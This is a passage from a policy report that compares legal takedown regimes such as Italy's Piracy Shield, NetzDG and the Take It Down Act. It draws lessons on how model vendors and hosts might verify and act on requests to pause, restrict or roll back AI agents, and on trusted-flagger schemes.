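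| Italy's anti-piracy law of 2023, through the Piracy Shield platform | Accredited rights holders | Internet providers block a domain name or network address within 30 minutes | Nobody except the rights holder |
| EU terrorist content regulation, in force since June 2022 | A national authority | The hosting service removes the material, or blocks access to it throughout the EU, within one hour | The authority, before it issues the order |
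| US Take It Down Act, binding on platforms since May 2026 | The person shown in an intimate image, or their representative | The platform removes the image and known identical copies within 48 hours | The platform |
| Germany's former Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) | Users who complain | The social network deletes obviously unlawful posts within 24 hours | The social network |

Piracy Shield has the shortest deadline and the best-documented mistakes, and it gives selected organisations a privileged right to report. These features make it the most useful warning for anyone designing a fast channel for stop requests.

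### How Piracy Shield works

AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, runs Piracy Shield mainly to stop illegal streams of live football. A match lasts about two hours, so a block the next day is of little use to the league or the broadcasters. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A rights holder submits a list of domain names or network addresses, with evidence of the illegal stream. The platform stores the evidence and makes the list available to internet providers, which must block everything on it within 30 minutes. Neither AGCOM nor the providers assess the evidence first. The law makes the rights holder responsible for its accuracy.

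Rights holders sent 3,782 reports between February 2024 and June 2025, each listing about 14 names and addresses on average. More than two-thirds arrived on a Saturday or Sunday, when there are more matches and presumably fewer people at work to notice mistakes.

A domain name usually leads to one website, but thousands of unrelated websites can share a network address. In February 2024, less than a month after the platform began operating, providers blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites. More than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy. At the time, the platform had no procedure for requesting that a block be lifted.

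The next major mistake came on the evening of Saturday 19 October 2024, when a rights holder reported a domain name ending in google.com that Google Drive needs to work. Italians lost access to the service for several hours. According to TechSpot's *Tech giants urge EU to review Italy's anti-piracy measures amid overblocking concerns*, an industry association that represents Google and Cloudflare put the blackout at three hours and said that many users still had problems after twelve. Some effects lasted into the next day because computers temporarily store copies of domain records.

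An AGCOM commissioner, Massimiliano Capitanio, blamed an "erroneous report" by a rights holder. According to TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk*, the report was most likely part of a batch of otherwise legitimate ones. Anyone reading the batch would probably have recognised Google's name within seconds, so even a very brief check could have prevented the mistake. Four days later, AGCOM formally warned the streaming service DAZN, which had sent the report, to be as careful as possible with its requests and evidence. In its press release, *Diffida a DAZN e richiamo a tutti i soggetti obbligati* (2024), AGCOM reserved the right to take further measures if DAZN did not comply.

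An October 2024 change to the law introduced a way to ask AGCOM to lift a block, with a five-day limit. The owner of the blocked site or address has to show that no illegal activity is taking place. But AGCOM does not publish the list of blocks and has reportedly rejected requests for it. Since 2025, people have been able to look up a single name or address on its website, which helps only if they already suspect that Piracy Shield is causing their problem.

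### How many unrelated websites it blocked

Sommese and colleagues reconstructed the list from a copy leaked online. They checked it against AGCOM's lookup page and a similar one run by an internet provider, and confirmed 10,918 network addresses that providers had blocked by 4 June 2025. They then searched domain name records to find which other websites depended on those addresses.

The researchers found 7,114 names that were still wholly or partly affected, excluding those that rights holders had reported directly. Of these, 1,931 still responded when visited. By reading the pages, the researchers confirmed that 510 had nothing to do with streaming, including the sites of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Another 617 were streaming sites, and the researchers could not classify the rest. They also found 665 unrelated websites that had been affected by blocks but no longer were.

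Blocks on network addresses caused 508 of the 510 current cases, and all 508 came from 131 addresses, about 1.2% of those still on the list. An error rate based on addresses would therefore make Piracy Shield look fairly accurate, even though a single wrong address can cut off thousands of sites, as the Cloudflare block did. The figures are also a lower bound, because the researchers could not see every domain name in use and assumed that every name reported by a rights holder should be blocked. Under that assumption, the mistaken report about Google Drive would not count as an error.

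Of the 10,918 addresses, 10,766 (98.6%) were still blocked in June 2025. Providers had unblocked the other 152, but the researchers had no dates for these reversals, so they could not calculate how long one usually takes. They report that unrelated sites remained affected for about 320 days on average, but this covers only blocks that were still in force, so it doesn't measure how quickly AGCOM corrects mistakes.

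By contrast, providers had unblocked 55.8% of the domain names. The platform could originally hold only 18,000 names, and Sommese and colleagues think AGCOM removed old ones to make room, so the unblocking probably had little to do with complaints.

A long block can become wrongful even if it was correct at first. Illegal streamers often use rented IP addresses, and when they leave, the owner can rent them to someone else. The researchers found 453 addresses that someone had leased only after Piracy Shield blocked them, and 451 of these were still blocked. In one case, a Portuguese hosting company was renting an address that had been blocked since February 2024. The block disrupted 325 domain names for 16 days in May, and the company noticed only because it lost email contact with Italian customers. It asked for a different address and never found out about Piracy Shield.

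Sommese and colleagues could not always tell whether an unrelated site had shared the address with a streamer or had moved there later. A check before blocking can reveal a shared address, but only an expiry date or a later check would deal with a site that moves there afterwards.

Other countries have tried a similar approach with different safeguards. In France, the regulator verified a rights holder's report before internet providers acted, and blocks lasted for a limited time. Sommese and colleagues suggest that this time limit probably explains why there were few complaints about collateral damage. France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that Spanish providers have blocked addresses during football broadcasts since February 2025, making legitimate websites that shared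 those addresses on Cloudflare unreachable. An expiry date limits how long a mistaken block lasts, but the block still affects every website at the address while it is in place.

The benefits of Piracy Shield are harder to establish. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes a University of Padua study that found some evidence that it works. But Sommese and colleagues found that 4,039 of the 6,630 blocked domain names they tracked later pointed to at least one address that was not on the blocklist. Streamers may have moved to avoid the blocks, while sites unaware of them stayed where they were.

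### Cloudflare's refusal to block

In February 2025, AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to block more than 15,000 domain names and addresses, according to heise online's *Cloudflare record fine*. Cloudflare offers a free service that looks up the network address for a domain name, and people in Italy could use it to get around the blocks. AGCOM found that Cloudflare had not complied, and fined it €14.2 million in December 2025. One commissioner, Elisa Giomi, who had already called publicly for Piracy Shield to be suspended, voted against the fine.

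Cloudflare argued in court that AGCOM had issued the order without checking whether the reports were reliable, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. It also objected that the blocks were disproportionate and that an Italian regulator had no power over it. On 17 July 2026, the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, rejected these arguments and upheld the fine. De Agostini (2026), in *Piracy Shield, il TAR del Lazio respinge i ricorsi di Cloudflare*, reports that the judges found some of the objections had been raised too late, because AGCOM had explained in July 2023 how the platform would work. They also pointed out that Cloudflare had been invited to help define the platform's technical requirements. Cloudflare says it will appeal.

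Capitanio said the ruling confirmed that the feared over-blocking had never happened, according to Key4biz's *Cludflare ha perso contro il Piracy Shield e contro l'Agcom*. That is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of unrelated websites that Sommese and colleagues found blocked, or with the Google Drive block, which Capitanio himself had called a serious problem. The ruling establishes, subject to the appeal, that AGCOM can lawfully order such blocks, but not how often they hit the wrong target.

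The dispute also shows that a recipient may know little about the blocks it has to carry out. In December 2025, the court ordered AGCOM to give Cloudflare the records behind the blocks. In April 2026, fourteen months after the original order, the court was still ruling on which documents Cloudflare could see. A model vendor that had to stop an agent within 30 minutes would need to receive the evidence with the request.

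### One hour after an authority's order

The EU's terrorist content regulation gives hosting services only an hour to remove material, twice as long as Piracy Shield gives internet providers, but a private complaint cannot trigger that deadline. A national authority must first decide that the material is terrorist content and issue a removal order. The authority can take longer than an hour to examine the material before it issues the order.

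Authorities have used this power sparingly. Member States issued 349 removal orders from June 2022 to the end of 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders*. That is about 18 or 19 a month, compared with about 235 reports a month to Piracy Shield. An authority that handles so few orders can have someone read each one.

This does not guarantee that the orders are correct, and the total does not show how many were mistaken. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found that efforts to moderate terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. The finding covers decisions by both platforms and authorities, so it does not isolate the effect of the one-hour limit. Still, an official check can repeat the same mistake across many cases.

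Both the hosting service and the person who posted the material can challenge an order in court, according to VUB's *Regulating online terrorist content*. A court is unlikely to rule within the one-hour deadline, so its ruling will usually come too late to prevent a mistaken removal, though it can still reverse one.

### Two days under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act applies to intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a way to request removal, and to act within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this duty, can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

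Critics expect platforms to remove lawful images because leaving an image up is riskier for them than removing it. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to Take It Down*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a single complaint can be enough to prove a violation if it shows that someone sent a valid request and the image is still up. The Act has no equivalent of the DMCA's counter-notice, so it gives someone whose lawful image is removed no procedure for getting it restored. Requests can also be hard to check, because a moderator cannot see from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) notes, in discussing the Act's criminal provisions, that whether an image is covered may be legally uncertain.

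Supporters put more weight on the victims. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the agency's announcement that the Act gives people, especially children, a remedy against exploitation and extortion. People can copy an image for as long as it stays online, so a counter-notice that kept it up during a dispute could defeat the Act's purpose. The duty to remove images applies only to valid requests. In letters to platforms, Ferguson asked them to number each request and explain any decision not to remove an image, so the FTC evidently expects them to refuse some requests.

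There is little evidence yet to decide between them. The FTC wrote to fifteen major companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, shortly before the deadline. A day after enforcement began, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. These letters show that the FTC is pressing platforms to comply, but not how many requests platforms receive or how many lawful images they remove.

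### One day under Germany's NetzDG

The NetzDG raised similar fears, and there was more time to see whether they came true. Social networks had to delete obviously unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and usually had seven days for less obvious cases. They could take longer if a case depended on disputed facts or they referred it to an independent body. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, points out that networks risked large fines for deleting too little but no legal consequences for deleting too much.

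Despite this one-sided penalty, networks rejected most complaints. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* found that removal rates ranged from 10.8% at Twitter to 21.2% at Facebook, and concluded that the law had not made networks "take down, ask later". Google, by contrast, complied with 97.5% of copyright requests.

A low removal rate does not rule out over-blocking, because many of the complaints may have been unfounded. Suppose a network received 1,000 complaints, 50 of them justified, and removed 110 posts. Its removal rate would be only 11%, but at least 60 of the removals would be wrong. Heldt (2019) concluded in *Reading between the lines and the numbers* that the networks' published figures did not give legislators a factual basis for reassessing the law.

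Still, the figures show that a one-day deadline does not force companies to remove every post that draws a complaint. The networks had reviewers and extra time for hard cases. The maximum fine of €50 million applied to systemic failures to delete illegal content, so a single honest mistake was much less risky for them than it may be under the Take It Down Act.

### Which of these problems agents would share

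The four laws differ in too many ways to show how much harm a short deadline does by itself. In Italy, over-broad blocking occurred alongside shared addresses, the lack of any check, and slow reversal. A channel for stopping agents would also face the problem of shared addresses, but its designers could avoid much of the other two problems.

Agents often share network addresses and accounts. The bicycle-parts company cut off two repair shops when it blocked the price agent's addresses. The retailer's host could do something similar on a larger scale by closing a vendor account that serves hundreds of shops, which would be like blocking Cloudflare's address. The risk is much lower when the recipient can stop a single session or task. A law could therefore set a short deadline for a narrow stop and allow more time for closing an account or disconnecting a server.

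A vendor can also check a request more easily than an Italian internet provider, which would have to work out who owns the rights to a match and whether a particular site has a licence. The vendor can search its logs for a tracing string and look at what the agent is doing, and 30 minutes may be enough for that if someone is on duty. At the very least, it can check how many customers use the account before closing it. Whether it should pause the agent during the check is a separate question, because the delay itself may do harm.

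If nobody is on duty, a 30-minute limit could lead vendors to automate their response. They might then halt every agent named in a correctly completed form, much as Italian providers blocked Google Drive. Accrediting senders alone would not prevent this, because DAZN was accredited too. The vendor would need the right to refuse an obviously mistaken request without penalty.

A wrongful stop should be easier to notice than a wrongful block in Italy. The vendor knows which customer's agent it has stopped and can tell the customer at once, whereas the Portuguese hosting company had to discover the problem from missing email. But the agent would stay stopped until the vendor reversed the mistake, and Italy's five-day limit for reversing mistakes would be far too long.

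Another risk is that a block on a network address can outlast the agent. If the host blocked the rented server's address during the night and the retailer gave up the server the following week, the next customer could inherit the block. The host could prevent this by setting the block to expire automatically, for example at noon, unless the bicycle-parts company reported that the flood had resumed.

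## Deciding whether to pause first, and how much to stop

If the retailer's model vendor needs four hours to check a stop request, the vendor has to decide what the price agent should do in the meantime. It can pause the agent immediately and restart it if the complaint is wrong, or leave the agent running and stop it only after confirming the complaint. The better choice depends on how likely the request is to be valid, and on how much harm would come from wrongly pausing the agent or wrongly leaving it running.

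### When to pause before checking

Let p be the probability that the request is valid, and T the hours needed to check it. If the request is valid, the agent does h dollars of harm an hour. If it isn't, a pause costs a fixed amount s, for example to redo interrupted work, plus c dollars for each hour the agent is idle.

| | Request is valid | Request is not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, then check | 0 | s + cT |
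| Check, then stop if necessary | hT | 0 |

Pausing first has an expected cost of (1 − p)(s + cT), and checking first has an expected cost of p × hT. Pausing is cheaper when the second amount is larger than the first, which is the case when:

p > (s + cT) / (s + cT + hT)

The table applies this rule to invented figures, with c = $2,000 and s = $10,000.

| Hourly harm (h) | Time to check (T) | Cost of a wrongful pause | Harm during the check | Pause first if p is above |
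|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 4 hours | $18,000 | $200,000 | 8% |
| $500 | 4 hours | $18,000 | $2,000 | 90% |
| $50,000 | 15 minutes | $10,500 | $12,500 | 46% |

In the first case, a vendor that paused agents on requests with a 9% chance of being valid would wrongly pause about ten agents for every harmful one, and still reduce the total loss. A high share of wrongful pauses therefore doesn't prove that the vendor is making bad decisions. In the second case, the agent does so little harm that the vendor should be almost certain the request is valid before pausing the agent.

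Cutting the check from four hours to 15 minutes reduces the need to pause first, raising the threshold from 8% to 46%. This is because a harmful agent can do much less damage in the shorter time, while even a short pause incurs the fixed cost of $10,000. If pausing had no fixed cost, the threshold would be about 4% however long the check took. Even then, a faster check would be worthwhile because it would shorten both the harm and any wrongful pause.

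The first of the rule's two strong assumptions is that a pause prevents all the harm. If a pause prevented only half, perhaps because a script the agent had written kept running, the threshold in the first case would rise to 15%.

The second assumption is that a harmful agent's other work is worth nothing. An agent may do useful work for its operator while it harms someone else, and a pause interrupts both. If a pause cost just as much when the request was valid, the threshold would be 9% in the first case and 84% in the third. In the second case, no request could justify a pause, because the vendor would cause an $18,000 loss to prevent $2,000 of harm. The earlier price-agent example counted the retailer's $1,000 loss whether or not the request was valid, which gave a threshold of 25%. The simpler rule would give 20%.

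The calculation also counts a dollar lost by the bicycle-parts company the same as a dollar lost by the retailer. A vendor that pays for neither loss might not follow the rule unless it has a legal reason to.

### How courts and doctors handle the same choice

Judges make a similar decision when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the other side until the trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the US appeals judge Richard Posner (1986) wrote that a court should grant one only if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd. P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the court grants it. This is the pause rule with Hp = hT and Hd = s + cT.

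Posner counted only irreparable harm, since a court can order compensation for the rest later. In that case, a distributor wanted to keep a contract that its supplier had ended, and its loss was irreparable mainly because the supplier was insolvent and probably couldn't pay. The bicycle-parts company may also go uncompensated if it is unlikely to win in court, so a vendor should not treat the company's lost sales as repairable just because someone could in theory reimburse them.

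Posner admitted that the formula's factors "usually cannot be quantified", and he did not intend it as a new legal standard. Another judge, concurring in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, noted criticism that the formula and the stricter appellate review that came with it virtually abolished trial judges' customary discretion. A vendor's night staff may need less discretion than a judge, but they will have the same trouble estimating p and h. They could use rough categories, such as harm above or below $10,000 an hour.

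An 8% threshold would also be far too low for an American court today. According to FDA Law Blog's *Supreme Court Clarifies Preliminary Injunction Standard* (2008), a plaintiff must show that both success at trial and irreparable harm are likely. If vendors followed that standard, they would leave an agent running when the request to stop it had a 40% chance of being valid. With the figures from the first case, the expected cost would be $80,000, compared with $10,800 for pausing the agent. A lower standard is easier to defend for a four-hour pause than for an injunction that may last a year, though the judge in Posner's case had at least held a hearing first.

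Lichtman argues in *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) that courts should also count what a mistaken ruling gives the side that should have lost. Suppose a rival would earn $20,000 from a false complaint that paused the retailer's agent. Adding this to the cost of a wrongful pause would raise the threshold in the first case from 8% to 16%. Some of the rival's gain may be the retailer's loss, so this can look like double counting. Lichtman answers that undeserved gains distort incentives too, and here they would encourage more false complaints.

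Doctors have used the same kind of threshold to decide when to treat a patient. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an imperfect test splits the single threshold in two. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, and treats without testing above the upper one.

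A quick first check has a similar effect on stop requests. Suppose a vendor spends 15 minutes comparing a complaint with its logs before completing the four-hour check, and pauses the agent if the request passes. The quick check passes 90% of valid requests and 10% of the others. With the other figures from the first case, it is the best first step when p is between about 1% and 34%. If p is higher, the vendor should pause the agent at once, and if p is lower, it can leave the agent running until the full check is complete.

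If a request has a 20% chance of being valid, the expected loss is $7,650 with the quick check, $14,400 with an immediate pause, and $40,000 if the agent is left to run for four hours.

### Three hard cases

Some harm happens all at once and cannot be undone, such as when an agent publishes a file of customer records. In such cases, the vendor can replace hT with the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that it happens during the check. If there is a 10% chance of a $5 million loss, the expected harm is $500,000 and the threshold falls to 3.5%. If the agent has already published the file, a pause cannot prevent that loss, so the vendor should count only the harm the agent might do next. Any dollar figure for a threat to someone's life would be arbitrary, so the vendor could reasonably pause the agent on any credible report of such a threat, unless the pause would itself be dangerous.

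The second hard case is an agent that is halfway through a change. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults at different points while agents worked in simulated business systems. Four of the tasks had several steps, including a database migration, which changes how a database organises its information. If the fault came before the agent had changed anything, repeating the failed step worked in 77% of the trials in which the agent could otherwise do the task. If it came midway through a change, repeating the step never worked, and 82.5% of all trials left duplicate effects.

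When the agent checked what had already happened before trying again, its success rate after a midway fault rose to 26%, but all the successes came from one task, a cloud deployment. In the migration, the agent had created part of a table that did not match the database's records, and inspecting the table was not enough to repair it. Sah and colleagues studied accidental faults, whereas a vendor that deliberately pauses an agent may be able to choose a safer moment. Still, the results suggest that restarting an agent and letting it try again can make a badly timed pause worse.

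If a pause does damage m even when the request is valid, the threshold becomes (m + s + cT) / (s + cT + hT). Suppose halting the migration midway would cost $60,000 to repair, and the migration would otherwise finish during the check. The threshold in the first case would rise from 8% to 36%. But if the migration needs only ten more minutes, a harmful agent could do about $8,300 of damage in that time. The vendor should then let the migration finish before pausing the agent, even if the vendor is certain that the complaint is true, unless the complaint is about the migration itself.

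The vendor may be unable to tell from the model's traffic when a change is complete. An operator could solve this by designing its program to accept a command to pause at the next safe point.

An agent that is moving a patient's medical appointment might cancel the old one before it books the new one. If the vendor pauses the agent in between, someone else may take the new slot. Under Posner's formula, a court can add harm to third parties on either side, and here the patient's loss is part of m. The booking may need only a few more seconds, so the vendor should let the agent finish it and then pause the agent, or make sure that a person completes the booking immediately.

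In the third case, a flood of requests makes every check slower. If T rises from four hours to 40, the threshold in the first case falls from 8% to about 4%. Suppose an attacker sends 950 false requests while 50 real victims also send requests, so a request has a 5% chance of being valid. A vendor following the rule would leave all 1,000 agents running if checks took four hours, but would pause all of them, including 950 harmless ones, if checks took 40. An attacker could therefore get harmless agents paused just by slowing the vendor's checks.

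The calculation goes wrong in practice because it gives every request the same probability. The vendor could use software to check whether each accused agent had contacted the complainant's server, and group nearly identical complaints so that one person can review them together. Meanwhile, it could limit automatic responses to measures that do little damage if a request is false.

### From slowing an agent to suspending an account

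A full pause is only one way to stop the price agent's flood. The table lists five, from least to most severe. The assumptions are that a check takes an hour, that the flood costs the bicycle-parts company $800 in that time, and that each measure would end the flood. The costs are again invented.

| Measure | Cost to the retailer if the request is wrong | Act first if p is above | Evidence to require |
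|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent to one request a second | $10 | 1% | A plausible description from someone the recipient can reach |
| Withdraw its permission to repeat unanswered requests | $20 | 2% | Traffic records that show the repeats |
| Block its access to the bicycle-parts company's server | $40 | 5% | Confirmation that the sender controls that server |
| Pause this instance | $1,000 | 56% | A match in the recipient's own logs, and a reason why narrower measures won't work |
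| Suspend the account | $5,000 | 86% | Proof that several agents on the account are causing harm, or that nothing narrower can stop serious harm |

A narrow measure can require only simple evidence. If the bicycle-parts company controls the server and wants the agent to stay away, the recipient hardly needs to establish whether the traffic is harmful. The retailer would lose only one competitor's prices for the night. A rival could still abuse this to block the agent from its own server, but it could not shut down the retailer's other work.

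The recipient can also combine measures. It might slow the agent immediately, block the server after calling the sender back, and pause the agent only if the flood continues. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes interventions that can lead to one another. For example, a pause can end with a changed action, or a human reviewer can decide to narrow what the agent may do.

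Not every recipient has all five options. The retailer can use any of them, and a host could limit or block traffic to one address if its network equipment allows. A vendor may be able to halt a single session, but one that can only suspend whole accounts must meet the highest standard of evidence in the table. Such a vendor would be much better prepared if it built a narrower control before the first request arrived.

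Suspending a shared account repeats the mistake that Italian internet providers made when they blocked a Cloudflare address used by thousands of websites. Suppose the retailer bought its agent from a software company that serves 300 shops through one vendor account. If each of the other 299 shops loses $10 an hour, an hour's suspension costs them $2,990, while the flood costs the bicycle-parts company $800. Even if the vendor were certain that the complaint was true, the suspension would do more harm than good because it would mainly stop other shops' agents.

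An account-wide suspension can still be right if the harm is great enough. If the retailer's agent were doing $50,000 of damage an hour and the vendor could not stop it separately, the threshold for suspending all 300 shops would be about 8%. The vendor should then restore the other shops as soon as it can separate them from the retailer.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, also sets out graduated measures, from slowing a powerful AI system to shutting it down. One of its sponsors, Ted Lieu, points to an export directive of 12 June 2026 that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He objects that the government had "no graduated options" between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Lieu is arguing for his own bill, but the case shows how stopping a whole model can affect every customer who uses it.

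### When actions can be undone

A pause prevents further harm, but only a rollback can undo what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* separates the agent's context, which its operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which are only partly reversible. If the agent has placed an order, for example, deleting its memory of the order does not cancel the purchase.

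Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, whoever carries out the rollback must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. They sort agents' actions into five classes, shown here with examples from the retailer's business.

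| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Looking up a price |
| Restorable | Putting back the recorded state | Editing a private price list that has a saved copy |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Placing an order that the retailer can cancel for a fee |
| Hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to the shop's systems |
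| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending customers' details to a stranger |

These classes describe single actions, so they miss harm that comes from repetition, as with the price agent's queries.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that changed anything, they classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. The ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed exactly with only 75 of 148. The numbers are so far a rough guide, but a vendor should not assume that it can let an agent run and undo the damage later.

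Even a successful rollback can destroy other people's work. In small tests, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the original file, which erased the later edit every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. If the retailer's employees had corrected some prices after the agent changed the list, restoring the midnight copy would also erase their corrections.

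When an operator cannot restore exactly what an agent changed, it can try to compensate for the change. The Saga pattern, a database method from 1987, pairs each step of a task with an action that counteracts it, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes how the SagaLLM system prepares these counteractions when it plans an agent's task, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. This depends on finding the right counteraction for every step. If the system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) cannot find one, it assumes that the step had no side effects, so it could leave a payment in place and treat the rollback as complete. Waghmare and Sufi's system makes the safer assumption that an action it does not recognise is irreversible, unless trusted information about the tool shows otherwise.

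Rollback can affect the decision to pause as well as help with repairs. If the operator can easily reverse whatever the agent does during the check, h is low and the agent can keep running. If the operator can easily resume interrupted work, s is low and an early pause is easier to justify. The vendor usually cannot roll back changes itself, because it has no authority to edit the retailer's price list or cancel its orders. It can pause the agent and keep the logs, so that the retailer's owner can see in the morning what to reverse.

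## Trusted flaggers: deciding whose requests are handled first

The rule for pausing an agent depends on how likely a stop request is to be valid, which the model vendor has to estimate before checking anything. The sender's past record may be the best evidence it has at that point. The DSA formally recognizes this kind of evidence by designating trusted flaggers, whose notices platforms must handle first.

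### What Article 22 gives a trusted flagger

Under Article 22 of the DSA, an organisation applies for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that oversees the DSA in its country, and must demonstrate its expertise, independence from platforms and accuracy. According to the European Commission, only organisations based in the EU can apply, but the status is valid throughout the EU. It covers only the organisation's area of expertise, so a copyright group gets no priority when it reports a scam.

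Trusted flaggers must be independent of platforms, but they may work for the people whose complaints they send. Several on the official list are private anti-piracy firms.

Priority moves a notice up the queue but does not create a presumption that it is correct. Article 22 requires a decision "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. *Trusted Flagger* (2026), a statement from eco, a German internet industry association, explains that the platform reviews the notice early and removes the content only if it agrees with the flagger's legal assessment.

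Each flagger must publish a yearly report on how many notices it sent, what they concerned and what the platforms did. A platform with evidence that a flagger has sent a significant number of vague, inaccurate or poorly supported notices must inform the coordinator. If the coordinator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation, and it can withdraw the status if the flagger no longer meets the conditions. The flagger has a right to respond before a withdrawal. An organisation is therefore unlikely to lose its status over one honest mistake, though it could if it keeps making them.

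These rules would not help the bicycle-parts company. Article 22 applies to online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public. The retailer's host only rents out a server, and the model vendor sells access to a model, so probably neither would have to prioritize a trusted flagger's complaint about the price agent. Giving some stop requests priority would require a new law or a voluntary agreement.

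### How the system works in practice

Regulators had designated 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). The flaggers include child protection hotlines, fact-checkers, consumer groups, copyright holders and a few public bodies, such as financial supervisors that report scams. In May there had been just over 70.

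Trusted flaggers send about 0.1% of the notices that very large online platforms receive, according to a Commission figure cited by Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group. The Commission still considers these notices particularly important because of their "quality and reliability". The share alone doesn't show whether the Commission is right, since one notice that exposes a large scam may do more good than hundreds about single insults.

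For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers that had chosen to respond to an invitation. They did not interview platforms or regulators. One organisation had needed six or seven months and more than 200 hours to get trusted flagger status. The flaggers' workload was growing without any increase in their resources. An organisation in this position could hardly afford to have someone on duty all night, so a scheme for AI agents would probably have to pay its flaggers.

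Platforms worked with favoured complainants long before the DSA. A study that the Commission released in May 2026 identified 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, which often chose members by reputation (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Digital Services Act* notes that YouTube can admit or drop members of its own programme, whereas under the DSA a regulator decides. Model vendors could set up voluntary schemes for stop requests immediately, but a vendor might drop a flagger that complained too often about a valuable customer.

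### The draft guidelines and the responses to them

The Commission has been slow to explain how regulators and platforms should apply Article 22. *Trusted flagger guidance under EU Digital Services Act to be ready* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported that an official expected the guidelines by the end of 2025. The Commission published a draft on 29 May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version in the second half of the year. On 18 November, Jahangir still described the guidelines as a draft. The final version will not be legally binding, but regulators are likely to follow it.

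Consumer and industry groups broadly welcomed the draft but disagreed with parts of it. Euroconsumers wants more consumer organisations among the flaggers because they hear directly from scam victims. It supports the draft's position that a flagger can receive money from a platform and still be independent. It also wants regulators to treat a first problem differently from repeated failures, and to give flaggers enough information and time to defend themselves before they lose the status.

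eco's *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026) and a response from BVDW (2026), which represents Germany's digital economy, object mainly to new duties for platforms. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* is more concerned about freedom of expression. The table shows some of the disagreements.

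| What the draft recommends | What the responses say |
|---|---|
| Platforms verify that notices really come from the flagger, for example with two-factor authentication | BVDW wants platforms to choose the method |
| Platforms provide staffed contact points and an interface through which flaggers' software can send notices | eco and BVDW say that Article 22 does not require this |
| Platforms handle flaggers' notices faster, on average, than other notices about the same type of content | BVDW prefers the median, because a few hard cases can distort an average |
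| Regulators may examine commercial applicants more closely, including their accuracy | BVDW says that a commercial business is not in itself less trustworthy |
| A platform that reports a poor flagger assesses the problem in detail | eco wants the platform to submit evidence and the regulator to assess it |
| Flaggers report on each notice, including whether the platform disputed it | The Global Network Initiative wants platforms to publish how many notices they reject |

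The industry groups represent companies that would have to pay for these measures. Their objection to a prescribed login method is reasonable, but a system that gives priority to trusted flaggers' requests to stop agents would need some form of strong verification. Otherwise, someone who stole a trusted flagger's password could get many harmless agents paused in one night.

The Global Network Initiative also objects that the status lasts indefinitely, so an organisation could keep it long after its staff or funding had changed. It wants flaggers connected to governments to reapply every two years and meet minimum standards. But practice already varies. Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups* reports that Ireland's regulator awarded the status for three years. An expiry date would be even more useful for those who flag AI agents, because the skills needed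 to trace agents may change quickly.

### Police flaggers and private interests

*On “Trusted” Flaggers* (Appelman and Leerssen, 2022) classifies flagging arrangements partly by how closely the state is involved. Some are private agreements, such as those between platforms and hotlines for images of child sexual abuse. In others, a public authority endorses a private organisation, as under the DSA, or a public body such as a police unit sends the notices itself. The paper also distinguishes complaints that content is illegal from complaints that it breaks a platform's own rules. A platform that ignores a complaint about illegal content may become liable for that content, but it is usually free to decide how to apply its own rules.

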